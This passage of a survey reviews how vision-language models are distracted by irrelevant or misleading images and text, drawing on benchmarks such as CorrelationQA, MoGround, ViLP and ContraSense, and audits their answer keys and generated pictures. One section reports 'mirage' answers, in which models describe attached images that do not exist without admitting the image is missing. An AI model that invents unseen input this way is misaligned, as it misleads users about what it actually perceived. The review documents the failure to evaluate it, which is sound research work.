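Some of the harm may come from having any picture at all. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant pictures to multiple-choice questions that need no image. The questions came from OpenBookQA, a science test, and MMLU, a broad exam. The pictures were random pixels, a blank canvas or an unrelated photograph. They call the resulting errors modality interference, a modality being a type of input such as text or images. Some of their OpenBookQA results were as follows.

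| Model | Random pixels | White canvas | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 46.3% | 45.3% | 36.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.4% | 63.4% | 56.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 65.9% | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 86.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.0% | 88.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 89.5% | 89.7% | 89.2% |

Real photographs lowered accuracy more than blank canvases did, so the content of a picture matters even when it is irrelevant. The loss was about 9 points for InternVL2-2B, the smallest model, and half a point for LLaVA-NeXT-110B, the largest. Losses on MMLU were mostly smaller. Unrelated screenshots of phone apps were more harmful than photographs, cutting Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 85.9% to 69.3%. Screenshots contain many words, so this fits the finding that printed words mislead models more than pictures do, although Cai and colleagues didn't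 test whether the words were responsible.

They used the random-pixel image as the baseline for these questions. They never asked the questions without an image, so their results can't show how much the mere presence of a picture hurts performance.

Cai and colleagues tested the reverse, placing misleading text before questions about photographs instead of attaching pictures of wrong answers to text questions. Unrelated scientific facts lowered InternVL2-2B's accuracy at naming the object in a photograph from 91.9% to 88.6%, while a description that falsely linked a wrong option to the photograph lowered it to 25.5%. If pictures behave like text, most of the harm in CorrelationQA comes from the wrong answer and little from the distraction. Newer models were far less affected. The same false descriptions lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy only from 99.3% to 97.2%.

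One might hope that a model would do better if it thought before answering. Cai and colleagues told models to work through the problem in steps, first stating what information the image provides, then what the question asks, then whether anything is misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 8.4 points to an unrelated photograph without these instructions and 9.0 points with them, and its accuracy with random pixels fell from 85.9% to 77.8%. The instructions may be partly to blame, since their first step directs the model's attention to the irrelevant picture. (Small differences here need some caution. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the instructions, Cai and colleagues report 80.9% with an unrelated photograph in one comparison and 77.5% in another.)

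They also tested R1-OneVision-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to reason at length. Its accuracy was only 3.6 points lower with the unrelated photograph than with random pixels, less than half the original model's drop. But it had scored lower than the original with random pixels, so its accuracy with the photograph was practically the same, at 77.6%. Cai and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it sometimes identified the picture as irrelevant, but often treated it as evidence and interpreted it at length.

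Training specifically against the problem worked better. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions with irrelevant or misleading additions, and penalised any change in the answer when the addition appeared. They then tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions they had not used in training. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy with an unrelated photograph rose from 51.6% to 62.0%, less than a point below its score with random pixels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.6% with unrelated screenshots, but fell by 1.5 points with random pixels.

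### Counting only the answers a model already had

*Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as distracted only when it answers correctly from one source and then switches to a wrong answer after irrelevant material from the other source appears. The resistance rate in *SHALE* also starts from answers the model already gets right.

This requires items whose answer is in the image or in the text, but not in both. Zhou and colleagues started from captioned photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans, and had a language model write four-option questions. In one item, the caption describes a painting of the abduction of Helen of Troy, and the question is about the colour of a flag on a mast, which only the painting shows. The same language model then tried each question with the image alone, the caption alone and both together. They kept an item only if either the image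 or the caption was enough by itself and the other was not, which removed 74.5% of the candidates. Two people checked 250 of the items and judged that about 97% met the condition.

The zebra question resembles the items whose answer is in the text. On those items, the rate at which an added picture changed a right answer was at most 0.5% for each of the seven open models. The models answered at least 99% of these items correctly from the text, so Zhou and colleagues considered the questions too easy to show whether the models are robust. They therefore also tried reading-comprehension passages from school exams, paired with unrelated pictures from the web. On these, the rate ranged from 0.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 8.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

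Surprisingly, LLaVA-1.5-7B was the most distractible model. In CorrelationQA it hardly reacted to pictures, which Han and colleagues credited to its training. The tests differ in several ways, including the multiple-choice format and the long passages, but the result makes it hard to call LLaVA generally immune to unhelpful images.

Zhou and colleagues have an explanation that would cover it. Across models, subjects and both directions of distraction, they found that a straight line fits the rates well:

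distraction rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy without the distraction (both in %)

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 66% of the exam questions from the passage alone, and the line predicts a rate of about 10% for that score. The correlation over 70 combinations of model, subject and direction was −0.90. To test whether some other difference between models was the cause, the researchers shrank the images so that the same model saw them less well. Captions then distracted it more, along the same line.

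The pattern also holds for individual questions, where distraction mostly changes answers that a model only narrowly favored. Before adding any caption, Zhou and colleagues measured how far a model's score for the right option exceeded its score for the highest-scoring wrong option. When an answer that later flipped is compared with one that didn't, the flipped answer had the smaller lead 87% of the time on the main set and 92% on the harder one.

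This suggests that pictures of plants in CorrelationQA may mislead models because the models know less about plants. Han and colleagues believe the reason is that plants are easy to draw. Average accuracy with factual images was only 0.58 for plants, compared with 0.84 for people. Text-only accuracy by category would help show which explanation is right, but Han and colleagues don't report it.

MoGround deliberately contains no conflicts, so its rates measure the effect of irrelevant pictures and are weak evidence about pictures that point to a wrong answer. Most of its other findings are about captions that distract a model from an image. Telling models that the caption might be irrelevant didn't help. Asking them to reason step by step increased distraction on all three sets of questions, by 57%, 20% and 158%, although the 158% increase started from a very low rate. These were small open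 models that the researchers prompted to reason, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the only commercial models in the study, abandoned 9.1% and 11.7% of their right answers when a person had written the caption to distract them, compared with an average of 27.4% for the open models. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either commercial model with distracting pictures.

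### Answering as if there were a picture

The decomposition into help and harm assumes that A_0 is a neutral starting point, where the model has only the question. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Mirage*. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching any picture. Each model answered, on average, more than 60% of the questions without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing any doubt. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported a Texas number plate and a crowd of ninety-eight people. They call such an answer a mirage rather than a hallucination because the model invents the entire input, not just a detail of it.

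The mirage rate depended on the prompt's wording. With an added instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which is common in benchmark tests, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' own chat apps reported more often that no image had arrived, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed the difference. GPT-5 judged only whether answers acknowledged the missing image or showed uncertainty, so a confident answer from general knowledge would also have counted as a mirage.

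Four models then answered questions from six established image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. They kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This is a serious flaw in benchmarks meant to test vision, but high text-only accuracy is desirable in CorrelationQA. Its questions are meant to contain everything needed to answer them, and a picture can only cause an error if the model could answer correctly without it.

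Asadi and colleagues compared two ways of leaving the image out. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions with no comment on the missing image, and then again with a note that the image had been removed and an instruction to guess. Accuracy was lower with the note on all three benchmarks. They think that when the model behaves as though it has an image, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it ignores when told to guess. They acknowledge that this is an inference from scores, and a simpler possibility is that the note makes the model more cautious. Either way, the baseline A_0 depends on the prompt. A researcher who tells the model that the image is missing may get a lower A_0, and so report less harm from spurious images, than one who says nothing. The zebra question, which makes sense without a picture, may be less sensitive to this than a question about an X-ray.

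Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. Doing so left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter is partly responsible for the drop because it keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeats its earlier answers will score zero.

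*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) follows up the mirage study by testing models with blank images and with real scans other than the one the question is about. It then trains a small add-on to the language model that contrasts the correct image for a question with incorrect ones, so that the model learns to decline when the evidence is missing. After training, the models no longer answered from blank images. The remaining failures were on wrong images of the right kind, and the models also began to refuse some valid images. A picture of a giraffe attached to a question about a zebra is also a wrong image of the right kind, so it is probably among the harder cases to train away. However, the model should not decline in that case, because the text is enough to answer the question.

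### Newer models

No one appears to have published CorrelationQA scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the drops of 0.19 and 0.46 do not describe current models. Newer models did better than older ones in the study by Cai and colleagues, which suggests that current drops with generated images could be considerably smaller.

The nearest recent equivalent of the rendered-text condition comes from Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, who tested 13 models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first established what each model believed, by asking every question five times without any evidence and keeping only those that got the same answer each time. They then supplied a passage that contradicted that answer, either as ordinary text or as an image of the same text, and counted how often the model adopted the passage's answer in all three of its replies.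 To compare the two forms they used a normalised gap:

G = 100 × (rate with image − rate with text) / (rate with image + rate with text)

A positive gap means that the model adopted the passage's answer more often when the passage was an image than when it was plain text. On ConflictQA, where a language model had written the contradicting passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 42.9 and adopted the passage's answer about 2.5 times as often with images. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 15.3, or about 1.4 times as often. Nine of the 13 models had positive gaps, but six of those were below 5, which is close to no difference. The two LLaVA models, from a later generation than the ones in CorrelationQA, adopted the passage's answer more often with plain text. On a second set of questions, the gap shrank to 22.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.8 for GPT-5.4.

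So words in an image can still lead recent models to change answers they give consistently without the image. It is harder to tell from these figures how often models give way, because G compares two rates and would be the same for a model that gave way in 5% and 2% of cases as for one that gave way in 50% and 20%. The material also differs from CorrelationQA's. A full passage arguing for an answer is better evidence than the single word "giraffe" on a white square, and a model that accepts that answer isn't necessarily making a mistake.

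## Experiments in which the picture is right and memory is wrong

A model that answers "giraffe" to the zebra question has relied on the picture over its memory. The blue strawberry and similar items test for the opposite mistake, answering from memory when the picture shows something else. Researchers usually have to generate or edit the pictures for these items, because things like five-legged dogs are rare. Most studies with such items conclude that models rely on pictures too little, whereas CorrelationQA found that they rely on them too much.

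### Square wheels and five-legged dogs

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *PhD*, wrote a few descriptions such as "a car with square wheels" by hand and had ChatGPT write more. Two image generators, Doubao and DALL-E 3, then drew 750 pictures. Each picture has one question whose answer is yes (does the car have square wheels?) and one whose answer is no (does it have round wheels?). The score combines the share of each that a model gets right:

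score = 2 × R_yes × R_no / (R_yes + R_no)

A model that always says yes gets none of the "no" questions right and scores 0.

LLaVA-1.5 scored higher on these strange pictures than on everyday photographs (0.534 against 0.443), although lower scores would be expected if stored knowledge regularly overrode the picture. Qwen-VL, the best open model in the study, did worse on the strange pictures at counting (0.475 against 0.611) but better at judging emotions (0.820 against 0.561). The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues made the photograph questions hard in another way, by asking about wrong details that suited the photograph, such as whether a black motorcycle near a red bus was red. False text had a much larger effect than strange content. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.011 when a passage contradicting the photograph came before the question, even though the prompt included an instruction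 to follow the image.

Some of the items are also doubtful. One description puts books in a swimming pool, and the matching "no" question is whether the pool contains water, but a pool with books in it may well contain water. Another item treats a one-humped camel as contrary to common sense, although dromedaries have one hump.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, built a benchmark called ViLP whose items look remarkably like the zebra item. One question asks for the "tall animal with the longest neck shown". The words suggest a giraffe, but depending on the picture, the right answer may be an elephant or a camel. Luo and colleagues set conditions for a good item in terms of probabilities, where Q is the question and I the picture:

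- P(familiar answer | Q) is high.
- P(pictured answer | Q) is low.
- P(pictured answer | Q, I) is high.
- P(familiar answer | Q, I) is low.

Each of the 300 questions has three pictures, one that fits the familiar answer and two that contradict it. A statement that points to the familiar answer comes before the question. People got about 98% right, and GPT-4o got 66.17%.

The scores in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* need more interpretation because its ContraSense benchmark asks six multiple-choice questions about each counterintuitive picture, and a model gets credit only if all six answers are right. GPT-4.1 scored 60.03% on these pictures and 86.08% on ordinary generated ones. On the counterintuitive pictures, the other seven models scored between 35.89% and 54.02%, and people scored 96.04%. If errors on the six questions were independent, a model that answered 92%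 of individual questions correctly would score about 61% (0.92⁶). GPT-4.1 may therefore have misread far fewer details than its score suggests.

The gap between the two sets also comes partly from their different questions. The ordinary set replaces questions about what is strange in the picture with common-sense questions about matters such as function. When the researchers swapped the pictures for random noise, models still averaged more than 95% on the ordinary set's common-sense question, so they didn't need the pictures to get those points.

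In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) object that PhD and ViLP put the familiar fact into the prompt, so the wording may cause the error. Their own prompts are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They used image generators to add a leg to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and wrote code to alter flags and chessboards. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of all answers matched the familiar fact. Accuracy was 1.01% on birds with three legs.

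This is strong evidence that models can miss what a picture shows, because the questions don't suggest the wrong answer and the models have plainly learned about the subjects. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, so the background contributes to the error.

### Edits that models mostly noticed

Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025) got a different result with edited photographs in *KOALA*, also known as SegSub. Their software outlines the object that a question is about. Stable Diffusion then replaces the object with one of a different colour or shape, or another program removes it and paints in the background. About 35,000 of roughly 200,000 edited examples passed automatic checks.

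When the colour or shape had changed, models gave the old answer only about 20% of the time. That figure may overstate their reliance on memory, because the old answer may sometimes have been right. Two people who checked a sample judged that the new label matched the picture in only 76% of cases.

Removing the object produced many more errors. The correct response was then that the picture didn't contain the answer, but no model gave it more than 30% of the time. In one pair of pictures, the researchers erased a baseball bat from the hands of a child in a field and from those of a batsman in a full stadium. Asked what each was holding, ChatGPT answered that the child was holding nothing but that the batsman had a bat. Carragher and colleagues concede that the task "may seem unreasonable", since a model's guess could be the right answer to a common-sense question, but they argue that people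 notice at once that something is odd.

MMKC-Bench, which researchers also cite as evidence that models prefer stored knowledge, uses a different design. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, left the pictures unchanged and falsified the accompanying text. The model might receive a photograph of the Empire State Building with a passage calling it the Eiffel Tower, then have to name the building in a picture. The benchmark has 1,573 such pieces of knowledge and 3,381 images.

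On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its original answer 67% of the time and adopted the false one 30% of the time. GPT-4o mini's figures were 66% and 27%, and InternVL3-8B's were 49% and 41%. Jia and colleagues present this as a reluctance to use outside evidence, which matters for systems that look things up. But the outside evidence was false, so the models were right to keep their original answers, which for the building also agreed with the picture. When the models had to answer in their own words about facts that a picture can't show, such as a person's year of birth, all three adopted the false answer more often than they kept their own.

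### Whether models can see what they fail to report

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may be unable to count legs, or may be able to but answer from memory. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to distinguish these two explanations by putting worked examples in the prompt. Before asking how many legs a three-legged peacock has, they show the model pictures of other animals, each with the question and the correct count. The model's weights don't change, so a few examples are unlikely to give it an ability it lacked.

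With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on pictures that contradicted common knowledge and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The tasks were counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations. If the examples had only taught the answer format, both groups should have improved by similar amounts. Wang and colleagues describe what happens with a sum over possible ways of answering, s:

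P(answer) = Σ P(answer | s) × P(s | examples)

A model can answer by recognising the peacock and recalling how many legs peacocks have, or by counting the legs in the picture. The examples make the model more likely to count.

However, the examples may simply have shown models that strange answers were acceptable, since the researchers included both ordinary and altered animals where possible. A model that had taken the third leg for a drawing error would then learn to count it.

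In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model no examples and instead blocked the parts of the image representation that encoded "peacock" or another cue to the familiar answer. The counting accuracy of Gemma-4 31B, an open Google model, rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts had a smaller effect. The prompt had not changed, so recognising the animal must have been causing some of the errors.

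In the counting task, the method raised Qwen3-VL 32B's score by 32.6 points on altered animals but lowered it by 7.0 points on ordinary ones. Examples also did not reliably improve results when models counted between 8 and 16 plain shapes, where memory of animals plays no part. Vo and colleagues had found that examples helped little. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to too few examples with too little variety in the answers.

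### Why the two groups of tests seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring, because following the picture is correct in one kind of test and wrong in the other. A model that followed the picture half the time, whatever the question, would do badly on both. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model, but the scoring doesn't explain why a model follows the picture in some cases and not others.

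The wording of the question affects accuracy. Golovanevsky and colleagues found much the same effect in three models as Lietzow and colleagues did with their "usually" questions. With a recoloured picture, the models were right 82% to 84% of the time about "this" strawberry but only 38% to 47% of the time about "most" strawberries, compared with 84% to 87% with a normal picture.

Explicit instructions also make a large difference in newer models. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used 499 pictures from WHOOPS!, a collection of images that designers made to violate common sense. Gemini 3 Flash wrote questions that a person could answer from common sense without looking at the picture. In one condition, the models received only the picture and the question. In another, they also received a false sentence supporting the common-sense answer and a strong instruction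 to give the picture priority.

| Model | Picture and question only | With the instruction and a false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 62.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 80.8% |

Every model did better with the instruction, by between 20 and 63 points, despite the false sentence. The low scores in the first column therefore can't be due to poor vision alone. Many of the answers there probably came from models treating the question as one about things in general rather than about the picture. The instruction may not account for all of the improvement, because the prompts differed in other ways too, and the false sentence may have helped by drawing attention to the strange part of the picture.

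Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Vo and colleagues asked about "this animal", which refers to the picture, and the models answered from memory. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked about "most" strawberries, which refers to general knowledge, and the models often answered from the picture. If models simply used the source the question referred to, both results would have been reversed.

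How easily the model can see the relevant detail may account for more of the difference. A giraffe is easy to see, and so is a blue strawberry, because the colour covers the whole fruit. An extra leg takes up a small area, and the model has to find and count the legs. In the PhD results, Qwen-VL scored 0.758 on strange attributes such as colours and shapes but 0.475 on strange numbers. Vo and colleagues also made grids in which one cell broke the pattern, and models often gave the answer that fit the pattern. The models had no stored knowledge of these grids, so they can miss a small anomaly even when it doesn't contradict anything they remember.

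Lietzow and colleagues studied how vision-language models answer questions about colour by switching off some of their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When a question asked for an object's usual colour, switching off 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads changed the answer to the colour in the picture in 68% to 96% of cases. When the question asked for the colour shown, switching off the same heads changed at most 7.5% of answers. The researchers conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need extra processing to answer from memory. They analysed only questions about colour, and only cases that the model had answered correctly under both wordings, so the conclusion may not hold for other tasks, such as counting legs.

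Models also learn some facts better than others. Every model's training data includes countless statements that dogs have four legs. The questions in *KOALA* include the colours of particular bird species and of a horse that one athlete rode at the 2008 Olympics, which models have probably learned less well. That would help explain why the old answers appeared so rarely, and it fits the earlier finding from MoGround that distractions mostly change answers a model only narrowly favours. But the *KOALA* edits were also easier to see than a fifth leg, which could also explain the result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the same property, such as colour, in objects whose usual colour a model has learned well and in objects whose usual colour it has barely learned.

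Model age does not fully explain why the 2023 models in CorrelationQA relied on pictures more than the 2025 models tested by Vo and colleagues. The models that answered the "most strawberries" question from the picture were released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models also don't steadily improve at reporting strange pictures. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 27B got 44.1% right without examples, while the older and slightly larger Qwen3-VL 32B got 69.9%.

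Model size may matter more. Lietzow and colleagues found that, when shown a recoloured picture, Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual colour instead of the one shown 17.7% of the time with 3 billion parameters and 55.7% with 7 billion. Jia and colleagues likewise found that larger versions of that model kept their original answers more often. If the trend continues, the largest models should do better on CorrelationQA but may be more likely to say that a five-legged dog has four legs.

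### What the right answer to a misleading picture is

Golovanevsky and colleagues hold that a question about "this" strawberry is about the picture. They don't apply the rule to CorrelationQA, but a critic could, because the zebra question also uses the word "this". A user who attaches a picture of a giraffe and asks "What is it?" may well mean the animal in the picture and have described it badly. Similarly, if a visitor to a zoo points at a llama and asks where this camel comes from, a helpful keeper talks about llamas. On this view, an answer based on the picture is cooperative, and the benchmark penalises it.

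Han and colleagues designed their items on the opposite assumption, that the text is enough to determine the answer and the picture serves only to mislead. In their favor, models usually give the right answer when no picture is attached. ViLP's own conditions also offer some support, because they require the picture to make the familiar answer unlikely, and a picture of a giraffe doesn't make "zebra" unlikely as the name of a striped African equine.

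Text-only accuracy shows that the model can answer the question correctly without a picture, but this defence is weaker than it looks, because adding a picture may change the question by giving "this" something to refer to. The description is a better argument. The visitor at the zoo has made one understandable mistake about a similar animal, whereas someone describing a giraffe as a striped relative of the horse would have got nearly everything wrong. The defenders therefore have the better case for the zebra item, though the critic's case is stronger for items whose descriptions are vague enough to fit the picture too.

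A few changes to the zebra item would help show whether models misunderstand what the question refers to or whether the picture distorts their answer even when they understand it.

| Change | Result if the model misunderstands the reference | Result if the picture distorts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Which African equine has black and white stripes?" | Accuracy returns to the text-only baseline | Accuracy stays below the baseline |
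| Add that the picture may have nothing to do with the question | Accuracy returns to the text-only baseline | Accuracy stays below the baseline |
| Remove the five-word limit | The model points out that the picture and description don't match | The model says "giraffe" without noticing the mismatch |

The "most" and "usually" questions about strawberries are close to the first change, and models still often gave the colour in the picture. "What colour is a strawberry usually?" is hard to read as a question about one blue strawberry, so these results favour distortion. But they come from open models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, and Lai and Huang's results show that larger models can respond strongly when told which source to trust. Those models were told to trust the picture, so the results don't show whether they would ignore a picture of a giraffe when told to. The first two changes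 could be tried on CorrelationQA's questions without new pictures.

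## Checks on whether the test items are correct

Every score so far depends on the test items being correct. In CorrelationQA, GPT-4 must have supplied one right answer and five wrong ones, each image must match its label, and the scoring rule must mark right replies as right. Any of these can fail, and some failures raise a model's score while others lower it.

### The answer key

Han and colleagues sampled 20% of the question-answer pairs from each category and checked by hand whether GPT-4's "correct" answer was true. It was true for 78% of the city questions and for 90% to 100% in each of the other listed categories. They attribute the low figure for cities to fictional places from films and novels, whose names clash with those of real cities. They list no rate for people, a category with 105 questions. They also report an average of 97%, but the twelve listed rates average 95%.

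These samples are small. Twenty per cent of 90 city questions is 18, so 78% means that 14 answers were right and four were wrong. The true share of correct answers in the category could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 91%. The perfect result for animals is also uncertain, because even if 13% of all the animal answers were wrong, a sample of 21 would contain no wrong answers about one time in twenty.

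Errors in the answer key mostly lower scores. If GPT-4 named the wrong city, a model that gives the right one is marked wrong both without a picture and with a spurious one. It can pass only by copying the wrong city from the supposedly factual picture. If 22% of the city answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the right city, whatever the picture, will score 78%. Its accuracy drop will still be zero, so errors in the key affect the drop less than they affect the accuracies used to calculate it.

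The size of the benchmark is uncertain. The question counts for the categories exceed the stated total by 90, and the image counts add up to 7,748 instead of the stated 7,308. The city and materials categories each have 90 questions, and some captions in the paper give 12 categories instead of 13, so Han and colleagues may have calculated the total before they added one of the two. The food row lists 500 images for 100 questions, while every other category has six images per question. If food had 600 images and one 90-question category were left out, the image total would be 7,308. Most of the published average scores match simple means over all 13 categories, so the discrepancy probably didn't affect them. One exception is GPT-4V's average drop with generated images, which is published as 0.32 but comes to 0.30 across the categories.

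An error rate of about 5% in the answer key isn't unusual, even for photographs that people have labelled. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked POPE, a widely used hallucination test in which a model says whether a named object is present in a COCO photograph. Two people relabelled the 500 photographs. Where the original answer was "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong, including a "motorcycle" that was a scooter, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Where the original answer was "no", only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous, mostly because the first annotators had missed something small, such as a person in the background.

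Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. On POPE's main measure, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The models' original scores were all within five points of one another, so a modest number of bad labels was enough to reorder them. Errors of this kind are less likely to reverse the larger gaps in CorrelationQA, such as the one between Qwen-VL and LLaVA, than the small ones.

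### Wrong answers that are arguably right

One CorrelationQA question describes a large North American bear with a prominent shoulder hump, which powers its forelimbs for digging. The answer key lists grizzly bear as correct, and the five answers marked wrong include the Kodiak bear. Kodiak bears, which live on islands off Alaska, are brown bears like grizzlies and have the same hump, so "Kodiak bear" also fits the description reasonably well. Han and colleagues checked only the answers that GPT-4 gave as true, so their check could not have caught a supposedly false answer that also fits.

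It is hard to predict which way such an item biases the result. A generated Kodiak bear looks much like a grizzly, so a model that follows the picture may say "grizzly bear" and pass, even though it didn't resist a misleading image. Another model may fail for saying "Kodiak bear", which isn't clearly a mistake. The damage to this question is limited because the other four wrong answers don't fit the description as well.

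Five experts reviewed ContraSense, the benchmark of counterintuitive pictures in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, working independently and then cross-checking their results. They looked for questions with more than one right option, unclear references, and questions that give away their own answer, such as "What color is the green tiger in the image?" The experts corrected the wording of some questions and threw out pictures in which the relevant object was small or peripheral. About three-quarters of the candidates were dropped, but these included usable pictures that didn't suit the design, so that share isn't an error rate.

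The human score of 96.04% is better evidence that the review worked. A picture counts as correct only if all six answers are right, so at most about 4% of the pictures could have a wrong answer key or an unanswerable question. The score doesn't show whether any questions leak their answers, because people would get those right too.

### Pictures that don't show their label

Han and colleagues thank several people for verifying and proofreading CorrelationQA, but they don't report how many of its pictures show what they were meant to show. Some of the answers used to generate the pictures are ambiguous. "Cricket" is the correct answer to a question about a chirping insect, and "kiwi" is a wrong answer to the question about the ostrich. The prompt contained only the answer and some words about style, so the generator could have drawn a cricket match or a sliced fruit.

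*T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how often image generators make mistakes when given only a label. It used the prompt "An image of" followed by one of 1,600 specific concepts, such as a Bombay cat or a Shumard oak. GPT-4o compared each result with a reference picture and gave a point each for shape, colour, texture and distinctive details. On a scale of 0 to 100, DALL-E 3 averaged 55.5, Stable Diffusion XL 45.8 and Playground v2.5 45.6. Playground v2.5 is a later version of the generator that Han and colleagues chose over Stable Diffusion XL for CorrelationQA because of its realism, yet it scored no higher than Stable Diffusion XL here. This suggests that the pictures people prefer are no more accurate.

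The scores are low partly because the concepts are so specific. On a harder task that combined two concepts in one picture, Playground's accuracy score rose from 55.7 to 79.7 when the researchers replaced names such as "Basset hound dog" with plain ones such as "dog". Most generators can draw a giraffe, but they are more likely to fail on an animal like Baird's tapir, for which one drew a wild boar.

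Plants were among the worst categories in that study, yet they had the largest accuracy drop in CorrelationQA. If inaccurate pictures always failed to mislead, plants should have had a small drop. This is probably because a rose with the wrong leaves loses points for accuracy but still looks like a rose, so it can still suggest the wrong answer, which is what matters in CorrelationQA.

Generators can fail more completely when the answer isn't a physical thing. *Do I look like a `cat.n.01` to you?* (2025) tested how well they illustrate the entries of a taxonomy, a tree of concepts that runs from general to specific. All the models struggled with abstract entries, and some wrote the word into the picture, as Stable Diffusion 3 did for "murder". In CorrelationQA, such a picture would be close to a rendered-text image, which misleads most models more than a generated image does. For very specific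 entries, the models tended to draw the more general concept and leave out the distinguishing features. An emu drawn that way might be hard to tell from an ostrich, which would make it a poor wrong answer to the ostrich question.

Whether a picture conveys the intended idea depends heavily on which model generates it. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) asked six recent models to depict each of 150 abstract Chinese nouns without any writing in the picture. A vision-language model then scored every picture on questions derived from dictionary definitions. For "loyalty", the picture had to show sustained support or allegiance, not just two people standing together. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 passed on 90.4% of its pictures, Qwen-Image on 12.7% and NextStep-1.1 on 10.2%. The scores agreed only loosely with human ratings (a correlation of 0.362 on 90 pictures), but the gap between the generators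 is so wide that noisy scoring is unlikely to explain it.

A better generator might therefore make CorrelationQA's history and art pictures more misleading. But the pictures that passed in that study may not be suitable for CorrelationQA. GPT-Image-2 repeatedly drew freedom as a bird in flight. Someone who already knows the word is "freedom" will accept the picture, but a model that receives it with a question about something else may recognize only a bird.

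### Two audits of generated pictures

In *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, Lim, Choi and Shim measured factual errors in generated pictures with a method called I-HallA. They collected 200 prompts from science and history textbooks, mostly figure captions, and gave them to five text-to-image models. GPT-4o drafted five multiple-choice questions per prompt, and ten people reviewed them. For a methane molecule, one question was how many hydrogen atoms are connected to the central atom. GPT-4o then answered the questions from the pictures, and the score is the share of its answers that matched the facts.

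| Source of the pictures | Science | History |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.353 | 0.535 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.398 | 0.579 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.661 | 0.666 |
| Textbooks | 0.856 | 0.873 |

These scores overstate how often the generators make errors, because each model generated ten pictures per prompt and the ten participants chose the one with the most obvious error for the collection. The textbook pictures also scored well below 1, which Lim and colleagues attribute to noise in the questions or to GPT-4o's limits. Even so, the gap between the textbook pictures and the generated ones shows that a picture can fit its caption and still contain false details.

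How much those details matter depends on the test. A drawing of a methane molecule with three hydrogen atoms instead of four would probably still suggest "methane" to a model tested on CorrelationQA. But in a test of perception, where the model has to report what the picture shows, a model that correctly counted three hydrogen atoms would be marked wrong if the designers took the answer "four" from the image-generation prompt without checking the picture.

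*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having people label the pictures after seeing them. In this benchmark of moral judgement, each generated picture shows a situation and comes with several possible actions, and three people rate how acceptable each action is in that situation. If the generator strays from its prompt, the ratings still apply to the resulting picture.

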